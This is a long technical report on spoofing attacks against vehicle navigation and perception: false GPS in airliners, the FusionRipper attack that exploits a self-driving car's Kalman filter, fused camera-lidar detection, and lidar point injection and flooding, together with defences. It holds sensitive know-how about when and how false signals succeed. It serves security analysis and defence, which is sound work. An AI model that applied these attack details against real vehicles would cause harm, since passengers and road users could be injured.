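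Good results in the field data so far are weak evidence of how airliners would fare in a targeted attack. Someone aiming a transmitter at drones does not adapt to an airliner's crew or wait for a foggy night, and the transmitter often stays in a region long enough for crews to prepare.

### One false position in an airliner

In March 2024, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 777 flying over Pakistan at 32,000 feet received a warning to pull up, although the nearest terrain was far below. Tong and Churchill (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, traced the warning to GPS spoofing. OPSGROUP counts at least 16 essential aircraft systems that use GPS, including the one that produced this warning, which most people would not think of as navigation. The table shows how a false GPS position affects five of them.

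| System | What it takes from GPS | Possible effect of a false fix |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft clock | Time and date | The clock jumps to another date, and ground equipment rejects text messages as too old or from the future |
| Flight management computer | Position | The map shows the aircraft in the wrong place, and the autopilot may turn off course |
| Newer inertial units | Position updates | A backup that should be independent takes in the false position |
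| Enhanced ground-proximity warning | Position and altitude | The system warns of terrain that is not there |
| Position broadcast | Position | Controllers and other aircraft receive a false location |

The way a flight management computer selects position data can make spoofing worse. Many of these computers choose the most accurate source available, and a spoofed receiver may report high accuracy. Once the computer has accepted a false position, it may also reject real radio beacons nearby because their stored locations seem too far away. In September 2023, one spoofed aircraft nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance. Several crews have reported almost landing on the wrong one of two parallel runways because their map had shifted.

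Pilots can tell the computer to ignore GPS, but the receiver stays connected to the clock, the weather radar and the ground-proximity system. Some crews believed that this disconnected those systems too. Jamming is easy to understand because every system that needs GPS lacks the same input. During spoofing, the systems may fail at different times and in different ways, and the crew has to work out that the failures share a cause.

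The error can also outlast the attack. A receiver stores each satellite's orbital data with an expiry time. If a spoofer supplies false data dated in the future, the receiver may keep them after genuine signals return. It appears to recover at first because it still has correct data for the satellites then overhead. An hour or more later, other satellites rise, and the receiver combines their real signals with the false orbits in its memory. OPSGROUP suggests this as an explanation for a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, whose reported track stayed erratic for the rest of the journey after an early encounter with spoofing. The only sure remedy is a complete reset, and some receivers have had to go back to the manufacturer for one.

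### Alarms that crews learn to ignore

Basic ground-proximity warning systems use a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly and isn't affected by GPS spoofing. The enhanced version detects terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and altitude with a terrain database. This gives earlier warnings but makes them depend on GPS. OPSGROUP ranked spoofing's effect on this system as its greatest safety concern, because ground-proximity warnings have made it rare over the decades for crews to fly a working aircraft into the ground.

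According to FAA slides from 2024, a crew that hears a terrain alarm must either ignore it or carry out a mandatory escape manoeuvre, and they cannot turn down the spoken warning. Where their procedures allow, crews can switch off the look-ahead function, which leaves them with only the basic alarm. One commercial pilot told Hunt that pilots sometimes have to do this.

Obeying a false alarm is dangerous too. An aircraft near its maximum altitude has little speed to spare, so an abrupt climb could stall it. A climb that controllers do not expect may also bring it close to other traffic. One air-traffic centre recorded 36 activations of the enhanced system caused by spoofing and eight unannounced climbs in the first seven months of 2024.

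Crews stop believing the terrain alarm when spoofing makes most of its warnings false. Suppose, using invented figures, that on some route real danger sets off the alarm once in a million flights, and that false alarms are equally rare. A crew that hears it should assume about an even chance that the danger is real. If spoofing then sets off false alarms on one flight in a hundred, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. The equipment still detects mountains as well as before, but its warning is now much weaker evidence of danger, and the safeguard only works if the pilots act within seconds.

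OPSGROUP reports that crews already distrust warnings and respond to them late, and it fears that they will take genuine ones less seriously. An FAA guide quoted by Hunt warns that trust in cockpit systems is hard to regain once lost. The evidence is mostly crew reports and expert judgement. In OPSGROUP's survey, about 70% of 1,997 respondents rated their concern for flight safety as very high or extreme, but pilots who had encountered spoofing were probably more likely to answer. A stronger test would compare response times to genuine alarms before and after exposure to spoofing. If the effect is real, an attack can make later flights less safe even when their signals are sound.

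### What keeps the service going

Airliners keep flying through interference because they can still navigate by methods older than GPS. An inertial reference system starts from a known position and adds up the aircraft's movements. It needs no outside signal, and its error grows slowly enough for an ocean crossing. Radio beacons provide position fixes over land, instrument landing systems guide landings at most large airports, and controllers can give headings by radar. In 382 of the 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing at the centre mentioned above, the aircraft needed these headings because it could not navigate by itself.

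Ron Hay, the head of the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that passengers need not worry about safety and that the burden falls on pilots, airlines and controllers. This is mostly compatible with OPSGROUP's description of the impact as "extremely significant", because flights still arrive but have less margin if something else goes wrong. Aircraft that leave the Black Sea region without reliable GPS may also have to keep a greater distance from others over the Atlantic, which uses more fuel and time.

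Backup navigation aids help only if they are maintained. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids. The most serious case is the Azerbaijan Airlines flight that crashed on 25 December 2024, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. It lost GPS near Grozny, where fog made a landing by beacon difficult, and turned back after two attempts to land. Russia's president later said that Russian air-defence missiles, fired at a drone, had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet and Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, think the aircraft would have landed earlier without the interference. Investigators are examining a fatal crash near Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026. According to the preliminary report quoted by FlightSafety, a pilot-training company, the US military was jamming GPS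 in the area at the time, but nobody has established that the jamming contributed to the crash.

An uncrewed vehicle would need equipment to do each thing the pilots do. Pilots notice when the map disagrees with the view outside or with a controller's radar, so the vehicle needs a source of position independent of GNSS and software that compares the two. A check against physical limits would catch a container ship reported at 100 knots, but not a false position that moves at a believable speed. Pilots also decide which source to disregard, so the vehicle must be able to disconnect the GNSS receiver from every other system. It also needs a safe action for when it no longer knows where it is, and a rule for when to use the receiver again. It should not do so as soon as the signals look normal, because false orbital data can persist for a long time.

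Small drones are the hardest case because their cheap inertial sensors are less accurate. A steady accelerometer error of one thousandth of gravitational acceleration puts the estimated position about 18 metres off after one minute and 440 metres off after five, since the position error grows with the square of the time. That accuracy may be enough for an emergency landing but not for finishing a delivery.

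### Remedies and their limits

Authentication adds a digital signature that a spoofer cannot forge. Since 2025 Europe's Galileo system has let users check that its navigation data are genuine. The check works only on receivers that support it, and it does not protect against jamming. An attacker can also record signed data and rebroadcast them late, which changes the apparent distance to the satellite without altering the message. Shepard and colleagues recommended signatures for civil GPS in 2012, while warning that no defence was foolproof.

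An antenna array can help distinguish false signals from real ones by their direction. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones usually come from one place near the horizon, so the array can reject signals from that direction or at least detect them. This also works against jamming, but it adds cost, and replacing equipment across a fleet takes years. Receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies are a cheaper improvement, though OPSGROUP expects the benefit to be short-lived because spoofers can imitate the additional signals.

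Inertial navigation is immune to radio jamming, but it drifts and needs occasional position fixes. Cameras can provide these by matching the ground below to stored images, but only where the ground is visible and has recognizable features, which rules out fog and open sea. Gaur reports that armies are adding AI to drones so that the drones can navigate, and sometimes choose targets, without a radio link. Ships can also use positioning signals from the Iridium satellites. One Norwegian war-risk insurer gives a discount to customers who do, according to *Insurers brace for mega-claims as jamming and spoofing incidents ramp up* (2026), a post by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

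Authorities can also look for the transmitters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the FAA's efforts in September 2026. Its report *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had not finished assessing the risks. It also found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time, so the agency investigates only after someone reports a problem. GAO's article *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* adds that officials blamed tight budgets, and it attributes more than 230 delayed departures around Dallas in 2022 to spoofing.

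The FAA's parent department accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. Monitoring would help inside the United States, where controllers can already ask the military to stop a test if an aircraft is in difficulty. It would do less about the main sources, foreign armed forces. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets the rules for radio frequencies, has no authority over their military use.

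## Satellite spoofing against a self-driving car that combines several sensors

A self-driving car must know its position to within centimetres to stay in its lane, so it combines satellite positioning with motion sensors and a lidar, whose scans it matches against a detailed stored map. If one source goes wrong, the others should outweigh it. This redundancy is the standard remedy in reliability engineering, and researchers generally expected it to defeat satellite spoofing in practice. In 2020 a team at the University of California, Irvine, found that false GPS positions could sometimes make a production-grade system reject correct lidar readings.

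### What a second sensor is worth

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the aim of sensor fusion as a robot that stays robust to the weaknesses of individual sensors. The benefit is enormous if the sensors fail independently. Suppose that each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 hours and that either one is enough to keep the car safe. The chance that both fail in the same hour is then

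1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

But sensors on the same car share a power supply, software and weather, so some of their failures coincide. If 5% of each sensor's failures have a shared cause, both fail together at a rate of

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million per hour,

which is 500 times as often. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same cause would barely improve this figure.

An attacker who can disturb both sensors can deliberately make them fail at the same time. The rate of joint failure then depends on how often someone attacks and how often the attack succeeds, and tests of the individual sensors measure neither. The Irvine team's attack corrupted only one sensor and exploited the software that combines the sensors' data, which is a shared component.

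### How a Kalman filter weighs its sensors

That software is usually a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new reading. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found Kalman filters in 14 of 18 papers on this kind of localization from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019.

A real filter tracks position, speed and orientation together, but a single quantity is enough to show the principle, such as the car's distance to the left or right of the lane's centre. The filter first uses the motion sensors to predict this distance. It attaches a variance to the prediction, P, which is the square of the typical error. A new reading comes with its own variance, R. The filter calculates a gain, K, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

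K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The variance then shrinks to (1 − K) × P, because the filter treats every accepted reading as information.

Before the update, the filter tests whether the reading is an outlier. A common test rejects any reading that differs from the prediction by more than 1.96 × √(P + R). If the errors follow a bell curve with variances P and R, this test accepts 95% of unspoofed readings. The table applies these formulas to a GPS reading with a variance of 0.01 square metres, which means a typical error of 10 centimetres.

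| | Unsure filter | Confident filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction, P | 0.04 m² | 0.0025 m² |
| Typical error of the prediction | 20 cm | 5 cm |
| Gain, K | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Largest offset that passes the test | 0.44 m | 0.22 m |
| Furthest one false reading can move the estimate | 0.35 m | 0.04 m |

The filter is therefore most vulnerable when its other sensors leave its estimate uncertain. It then accepts larger false readings and gives them more weight, so a single one can cause eight times as much error. This behaviour is correct in normal driving, because an uncertain estimate should change more in response to new evidence.

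After accepting the false position, the unsure filter lowers its variance from 0.04 to 0.008, even though its estimate is now 0.35 metres wrong. If a correct lidar reading with a variance of 0.01 follows, the test allows a difference of only 0.26 metres, so the filter rejects the reading. If the lidar had reported a larger variance of 0.04, the filter would have accepted the reading but moved back by only about 6 centimetres. (These figures ignore the small growth in uncertainty between readings.) In the confident filter, the error of 4 centimetres is far too small to trigger a rejection, so lidar readings continue to correct it.

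### The FusionRipper attack

Shen and colleagues tested the filter in Baidu Apollo, self-driving software that was already running robotaxis in China. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 5.4 centimetres. Apollo took one GPS reading and five lidar positions a second, so the lidar had several chances to correct each false reading. The team did not have the filter's source code, so they searched by trial and error for the sequence of false GPS positions that would push the estimate furthest in ten seconds.

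Redundancy worked most of the time. With artificial, noise-free data, the worst error was 7.6 centimetres. The team then tested ten-second windows from a four-minute recording of a real drive in Sunnyvale, California. In 76% of the windows, even the best attack could not shift the estimated position by the 0.895 metres needed to leave a local road. But in 14%, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. In those windows the filter had started to reject the lidar as an outlier, which the team called the take-over effect.

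The effect was most strongly associated with the filter's uncertainty at the start and the uncertainty of the lidar position. Both arise from ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching. In dependability terms, the weakness is a dormant fault that comes and goes during a drive.

An attacker outside the car cannot see how confident the filter is, so FusionRipper, the attack the team designed, starts with a probe. The attacker follows the car and applies a small, constant false offset, which usually has little effect. If the car begins to drift within its lane, the filter is probably in a vulnerable period, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. As in the 2012 drone test, the vehicle's own correction moves it in the opposite direction to the error.

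The team set two goals, to drive the car off the road and to drive it into the oncoming lane. They used the Sunnyvale recording and five from a dataset collected by KAIST, a South Korean university. Together, the recordings covered four local roads and two highways. The KAIST recordings lacked the map that Apollo's lidar needed, so the team gave the filter perfect lidar positions instead. They also chose local recordings in which the filter was unusually confident, and both choices made the attack harder.

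| | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Error needed on a local road | 0.895 m | 2.405 m |
| Error needed on a highway | 1.945 m | 2.855 m |
| Average success, best settings for each recording | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Average success, settings chosen beforehand | 84.2% | 80.7% |

In the third row, each attack had up to two minutes, though successful attacks took about half a minute on average. Random false positions rarely worked. On the Sunnyvale recording, attempts to drive the car off the road succeeded 3.7% of the time with random positions and 98.0% of the time with FusionRipper.

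The last row better indicates what an attacker might achieve, because nobody could know the best settings for a drive in advance. For that test, the team chose the settings using four of the KAIST recordings and tried them on the fifth. Even these percentages come from attacks started at different moments within a few drives. Two attacks that begin a second apart face nearly the same conditions, so hundreds of successes provide much less evidence than successes on hundreds of separate trips would.

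The team used recordings from real cars but inserted the false GPS positions as data. They never spoofed a moving vehicle, citing cost and legal limits. When they replayed the Sunnyvale drive with Apollo's steering software responding to the false position, the attack succeeded in 97.0% and 93.9% of attempts. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. They assumed the pursuing car could track its target accurately enough, but did not test this on a road.

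### Later tests and commercial cars

In *The Ghost Navigator*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the same filter again, which they say Apollo used from version 2.0 through version 10.0. They repeated FusionRipper on a Baidu recording, with pessimistic errors in the spoofed positions and the attacker's timing. Its success rate fell to 59.5% for driving the car off the road and 45.5% for driving it into the oncoming lane. The first study had also tested position errors at three times the expected level and found rates of 84.3% and 74.2%. Practical difficulties therefore reduce the attack's success considerably but do not prevent it.

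The 2025 team's method did better than FusionRipper under the team's pessimistic conditions, with rates of 82.0% and 73.5%. It attacks while the car is accelerating or cruising at speed, without first waiting for it to drift. In noise-free simulations, the team found that the filter gave GPS more weight as acceleration increased. Shen and colleagues had found no significant link between the motion sensors' readings and the take-over effect, but they analyzed only one recorded drive. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the new method's attacks began during selected phases of a known route, while FusionRipper's began at random points.

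If acceleration does make the filter vulnerable to attack, the weakness is more serious than the first study suggested. An attacker has to discover the vulnerable periods that sensor noise creates, but can expect any car to accelerate after a red light. The new attack's timing was also more predictable. It drove the car off the road in 16.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, while FusionRipper averaged 20.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 12.3 seconds.

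Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also tested a small vehicle running Apollo 6.0 on a closed road at their institute. It travelled at 1 to 4 metres per second and struck the curb on a straight road and in a turn. The team again inserted the false positions into the vehicle's data without broadcasting a signal. The experiment shows that a real vehicle will follow a corrupted estimate into an obstacle. Neither study shows that a transmitter can make the receiver of a self-driving car in traffic produce the required sequence of false positions.

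It is also unclear how many commercial cars share the weakness. Shen and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether Waymo or General Motors was affected, because Apollo's was the only production-grade filter available to the public. They also tested two filters for general robotics, an open-source one and one they wrote from a published design, and FusionRipper succeeded every time. These results are weak evidence about well-tuned commercial systems, because the two filters were already wrong by more than a metre without an attack, and even random false positions drove the car off the road in over 95% of attempts.

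The team notified 29 companies before publication. According to its account in Synced (2021), an AI news site, 17 had begun to investigate and one was working on a fix. The team also advised companies that were testing without safety drivers to bring the drivers back. These responses do not show how many of the 17 had a vulnerable filter.

According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, satellite spoofing, like false motion readings, can drive a car off the road only if the false data dominate the fused estimate. A company could use its own driving logs to measure how often its filter's estimate becomes uncertain, how long those periods last, and whether they coincide with particular roads or manoeuvres. These measurements would give a better estimate of an attack's chance of success than the filter's average accuracy does.

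### Cross-checks and stricter tests

Shen and colleagues identified camera-based lane detection as the most promising short-term defence. Both of their attacks take the car out of its lane, which a camera could detect without using the global position. Many ordinary cars already had this technology, but Apollo used it only to calibrate cameras, and Autoware, another open-source driving system, did not use it.

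The team did not test the idea, and it has several problems. The alarm must not go off when the car changes lanes on purpose, and it must still work where lane markings are worn or missing. Researchers have also fooled lane detection with altered road surfaces. Even a perfect alarm would leave the car without a reliable position, so the car might stop in the middle of a highway because it could not find the shoulder. The defence would have replaced a loss of integrity with a loss of availability, and how safe that is depends on where the car is.

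A stricter outlier test is a simpler change, but it discards good data. The table shows the effect on the filter with high uncertainty from the earlier example, assuming one GPS reading per second.

| Honest readings accepted | Largest offset that passes | Furthest one false reading moves the estimate | Honest readings rejected per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.44 m | 0.35 m | 180 |
| 80% | 0.29 m | 0.23 m | 720 |
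| 50% | 0.15 m | 0.12 m | 1,800 |

A stricter test that cuts the attacker's largest step to about a third also rejects half of the genuine readings. With fewer corrections, the filter's position estimate becomes less certain, which is the condition the attack needs. In the example, if the filter applies the stricter test to both sensors, the false step and the allowed difference shrink in the same proportion, so the filter still rejects the correct lidar position. A stricter test for GPS alone would avoid that problem but make the filter rely more heavily on the lidar.

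Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring the filter's internal state, although they expect this to work poorly against small errors that build up gradually. They also suggest comparing the GPS and lidar positions. During a take-over the two should disagree for several seconds, which is a much clearer signal than one odd reading. But the car cannot tell from the disagreement alone which sensor is wrong. Lidar positioning can fail when the stored map is out of date, and GPS is then the better source.

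Always trusting the lidar when it disagrees with the satellite position would create a new target, because attackers can spoof lidar-based localization too, as *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrates. A third, independent source could show which position is wrong. The motion sensors can do this for a short time, until their errors accumulate. Lane markings can help with the car's sideways position but provide little information about how far along the road it is. Using any of these sources to correct the position, rather than just raise an alarm, requires another round of sensor fusion, which may have the same weakness.

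### Attacks on combined cameras and lidar

Self-driving cars also combine sensors to recognize objects. In late fusion, separate programs detect objects in the camera image and the lidar data, and another program matches the results. In early fusion, a single network combines data from both sensors before it identifies any objects.

With late fusion, designers must decide what the car should do when only one of two sensors reports an obstacle. If it brakes only when both agree, a false signal in one sensor cannot create a phantom obstacle, but an attack on one sensor can hide a real pedestrian. If either report is enough, hiding the pedestrian requires an attack on both sensors, but a false signal in one can stop the car. Two sensors cannot protect against both errors by voting alone. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which can fail if an attack reaches two of the three.

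Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven targeted sensor fusion, and only 15 of the 48 included tests in the real world. Researchers who had successfully attacked a single sensor often recommended fusion as the remedy without checking whether it would stop their attack. Because fusion has been studied so little, the lack of successful attacks on a particular fusion system is weak evidence that it is secure. The review attributes the shortage of fusion studies partly to cost, since a coordinated attack requires expertise in several kinds of sensor and access to a complete vehicle.

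The attacks in the few existing studies exploit fusion in different ways. The review describes work from 2024 in which Zhu and colleagues used physical objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at the same time and got past the redundancy checks. Such an object is a common cause of error in all three sensors. Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker could instead corrupt the lidar data while keeping it consistent with the camera. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points along the line of sight to a real car need not contradict the image. The camera is then working properly but cannot supply the distance information needed to expose the error.

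Khan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they pasted a pedestrian into recorded camera images and inserted a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. In their published example, the detector reported the false pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. They present this as proof that coordinated signals can defeat sensor fusion.

The simulation assumed that an attacker could produce both the false camera image and the false lidar points, although the researchers acknowledge physical obstacles such as the infrared filters on car cameras. The choice of detector is a bigger problem. The researchers call it a fusion model, but it was PointPillars, which their background section lists among the programs that process lidar data. If it ran in its usual form, the false image had no influence on the result, and the simulation showed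 only that a lidar detector reports a pedestrian when given convincing lidar points. A better experiment would give a true fusion model the false image alone, the false points alone and then both. The difference in success rates would indicate how much protection the second sensor provides.

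## False laser echoes, and the path from sensor error to crash

To create false lidar points on a road, an attacker has to get light into the sensor at the right moment, whereas a researcher running a simulation can write them straight into the data. Researchers did this with a real sensor from one metre away in 2015. In 2025, researchers did it to a car approaching at 60 kilometres an hour, starting when it was 110 metres away. Whether such a car would crash depends on how the rest of its driving system processes the false readings before they can affect the brakes.

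### How a lidar measures distance

A lidar's pulse travels out to an object and back, so

distance = speed of light × waiting time ÷ 2

An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) indicates an object 30 metres away, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions, and each echo becomes a point with three coordinates and a brightness (Sun, Cao and colleagues, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, 2020). Together the points form a point cloud, which detection software searches for clusters shaped like vehicles or people.

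A basic lidar accepts any strong pulse of the right wavelength as its own echo. An attacker can therefore set the distance of a false point by timing the pulse, and enough well-placed points look like an object.

Attackers can hide a real object from a lidar in two ways. They can move its points somewhere else, for instance so close to the sensor that the lidar discards them, since most lidars ignore very short distances as unreliable. They can also flood the receiver with rapid pulses, which scatters the object's points at random until no recognizable shape is left. Flooding does not require the attacker to know when the lidar will fire.

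### Ten years of experiments

The first lidar spoofing attack dates from 2015, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2024). In it, Petit and colleagues relayed a lidar's own pulses back to it and created more than 200 false points. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists the experiment as a test at one metre with no moving target and no self-driving vehicle, although *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) says it made a vehicle brake.

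A relayed pulse cannot create an object closer than the attacker's device. Suppose the device is 10 metres from the lidar and the attacker wants a phantom at 6 metres. The false pulse must reach the lidar 40 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, and the trip takes 33 nanoseconds. The device must therefore fire 7 nanoseconds after the lidar does, before the lidar's pulse reaches it, so the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire. In 2017 Shin and colleagues did this using the sensor's regular timing, but could inject only about ten points.

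A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 lidar points. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) had only 60 false points to work with on a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating lidar, so they searched for arrangements that the neural network in Baidu Apollo would accept as an obstacle. The phantom appeared 2 to 8 metres ahead, with a success rate of about 75%. Sun and colleagues used up to 200 points on the same model of lidar, from no more than 5 metres. Their attack exploited detectors' acceptance of sparse clusters, which detectors have learned because a car partly hidden behind another returns few points. Both studies tested perception software and simulated the driving.

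Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then tested nine lidar models from up to 10 metres, with the sensors stationary. Better equipment let them inject more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to form the shape of a nearby car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. But of the seven models on which they measured injection, they could choose the shape only on the ageing VLP-16, and most earlier research had relied on that ability. One other older model fires two pulses at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance. The five newer models varied their pulses in ways the attacker could not predict.

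Flooding still worked on newer models. It could scatter more than 5,000 points in an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars from a detector.

### A car at 60 kilometres an hour

A lidar on a moving car is a small target, and an attacker has to keep light on it for many consecutive scans. Earlier experiments had covered distances of at most 15 metres and speeds of at most 5 kilometres an hour. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside system that finds the sensor, tracks it and aims automatically. Their test site did not allow self-driving at high speed, so a person drove the car in those tests.

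| Attack | Lidar | Top speed | Driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Newer, random pulse timing | 60 km/h | Person | Detector usually missed the pedestrian |
| Hide a pedestrian | Newer, coded pulses | 60 km/h | Person | Detector missed the pedestrian beyond 40 m |
| Add a wall | Older | 60 km/h | Person | About 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 m |
| Hide a parked car | Older | 5 km/h | Autoware software | Vehicle hit an inflatable car |
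| Add a wall | Older | 15 km/h | Autoware software | Vehicle stopped and stayed stopped |

The detectors missed the pedestrian in some scans even without an attack. For the first two results, the next table compares the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian with and without the attack. It counts each reported attack success as a miss, and the figures under attack are for 60 kilometres an hour.

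| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, no attack | Random timing, attack | Coded pulses, no attack | Coded pulses, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The attack clearly worked on the sensor with random timing. Against coded pulses, it had a large effect beyond 30 metres but no effect visible in the figures between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop in the attack's effect at that distance to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's light. The detector's poor performance even without the attack is at least as important for interpreting the result.

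The samples are also small. A lidar typically makes ten scans a second, so a car at 60 kilometres an hour covers the stretch from 30 to 20 metres in six scans. The team made four runs at each speed, which gives about 24 scans at 60 kilometres an hour, so a rate of 96% would mean that the detector picked up the pedestrian in one scan.

The researchers emphasize the 20-metre mark because a car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. If the car first detected a pedestrian in its path at 20 metres and took half a second to respond, it would hit them at about 39 kilometres an hour.

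The slow tests were the first spoofing attacks on a vehicle controlled by self-driving software. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the inflatable car. These tests are good evidence that false readings can cause a collision, but only for a vehicle with an older lidar and a simple detector that groups neighbouring points. No single test combined high speed, a newer lidar and self-driving software. The team thinks a fast self-driving car would very likely be vulnerable too, though it acknowledges that companies such as Waymo may have defences. Before publishing, the team notified companies that use lidar.

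### From a false point to a hard stop

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how far the resulting errors travel through a vehicle. They drew each attack as a System Error Propagation Graph, which starts with the attack, continues through the errors in successive components, and ends with a physical consequence such as a collision. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to pass.

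The graph also includes ratings for each error's precision, continuity and distance. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error. Continuity is how reliably the error recurs from one scan to the next, and an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of scans cannot get the top rating at first. Distance is how near the error appears to the vehicle, with "close" meaning near enough to require an immediate response.

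One of the reviewers' examples is a phantom vehicle that makes a self-driving car brake hard. In the direct form of the attack, the phantom appears close ahead, the detector reports it and the planner brakes. The reviewers consider this difficult because nearby objects return dense clusters of points, and modern sensors make it hard to inject false points precisely, particularly within 5 metres.

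The other path starts with a phantom farther away that persists and seems to move. The tracker, which links detections from successive scans, treats it as one vehicle and can fill in the occasional scan where the attack fails. The prediction software then projects the vehicle's motion forward. If the phantom is 45 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the predicted gap in three seconds is 15 metres. The planner may therefore brake hard now, even though the attacker never placed a point nearby.

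This path requires a phantom that moves steadily from scan to scan. In the example, the gap shrinks by one metre between scans. When Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tried to hold a false point in place on the VLP-16, they measured an error of about 35 centimetres between scans. A tracker that averages several scans could probably still estimate the phantom's motion. On a lidar with random timing, the points would scatter much more, and the tracker might never identify them as a vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues say existing techniques can achieve the necessary continuity and movement, but the evidence for this seems strong only for older sensors.

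The direct path may also be easier than the 5-metre figure suggests. At 60 kilometres an hour, an obstacle 20 metres ahead already requires full braking, and the roadside system produced about 1,000 false points that formed a wall 20 to 30 metres away. This test also used an older lidar.

Real driving software can stop an error that passes through a researcher's simplified version. For example, one attack used objects placed around a parked car to make the software predict that the car would move. The driving software Apollo may skip prediction for objects that are not moving fast enough, so the error might end there. Hallyburton and colleagues found that simple lidar spoofing did not disrupt systems that also used a camera. However, only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in this review were tested against sensor fusion.

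Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that fooling a component does not by itself show that the vehicle will do harm. The point becomes clearer with probabilities, which their graph does not include. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack creates a phantom 90% of the time, that fusion keeps half of these phantoms, that the tracker accepts 80% of those, and that the planner brakes hard for half of the rest. Braking then causes a crash only if another vehicle is following too closely, say one time in ten:

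0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.018

An attack that fools the sensor 90% of the time would cause a crash less than 2% of the time. But if the attacker waits until another vehicle is following the target closely, the chance of a crash rises to 18%.

Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six criteria, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs handled uncertainty. The graphs can help find where an attack might fail, but measuring how often it fails still requires a test on a vehicle.

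### Random timing and coded pulses

The 2020 survey compared several early proposals for protecting lidar. Narrowing the angle from which the sensor accepts light would require more lidars to cover the same surroundings. The survey favored varying the shape of the pulses and rejecting any echo that did not match, because this was cheap and worked immediately.

Manufacturers have since introduced two similar features, mainly to stop lidars on different cars from interfering with each other. One of them, random timing, varies when each pulse leaves. An attacker can no longer predict the timing, so false points land at unpredictable distances and do not form a chosen shape. *ATLAS* (2026), a large simulated benchmark for lidar attacks, assumes an attacker who can synchronize with the sensor, so its attacks are more realistic for older lidars.

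The protection from random timing varies widely between sensors. When Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues sent random pulses at sensors with this feature, one accepted 28 false points, another about 3,200 and a third more than 19,000. A buyer therefore learns little from a data sheet that merely lists random timing. The feature also does not stop flooding, because an attacker who sends pulses constantly does not need to predict the timing.

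Coded pulses give more protection against flooding. The lidar sends pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them, and rejects echoes with the wrong gap. A flood can still match the gap by chance, but ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points from two such sensors. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues then developed a version of the attack that uses partial knowledge of the sensor's scanning schedule. It removed 96% of the points from one sensor and all of them from the other. Those were indoor tests from 2 metres. A third sensor had such a simple code that ordinary flooding was enough.

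A longer code would be harder for an attacker to match, but it requires more pulses. Doubling the number of pulses doubles the laser's power, which may harm people's eyes. Using power for the code also reduces the lidar's range.

### Checking the point cloud

Software can check for physically implausible readings. A solid car blocks the laser, so a cluster of points that looks like a car is suspect if the lidar also detects the road behind it through gaps in the cluster. Real objects should also move smoothly between scans. Such checks can catch crude phantoms, but Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues warn that checks based on the assumption that attackers cannot copy a real object's points may fail now that attackers can create thousands of false points.

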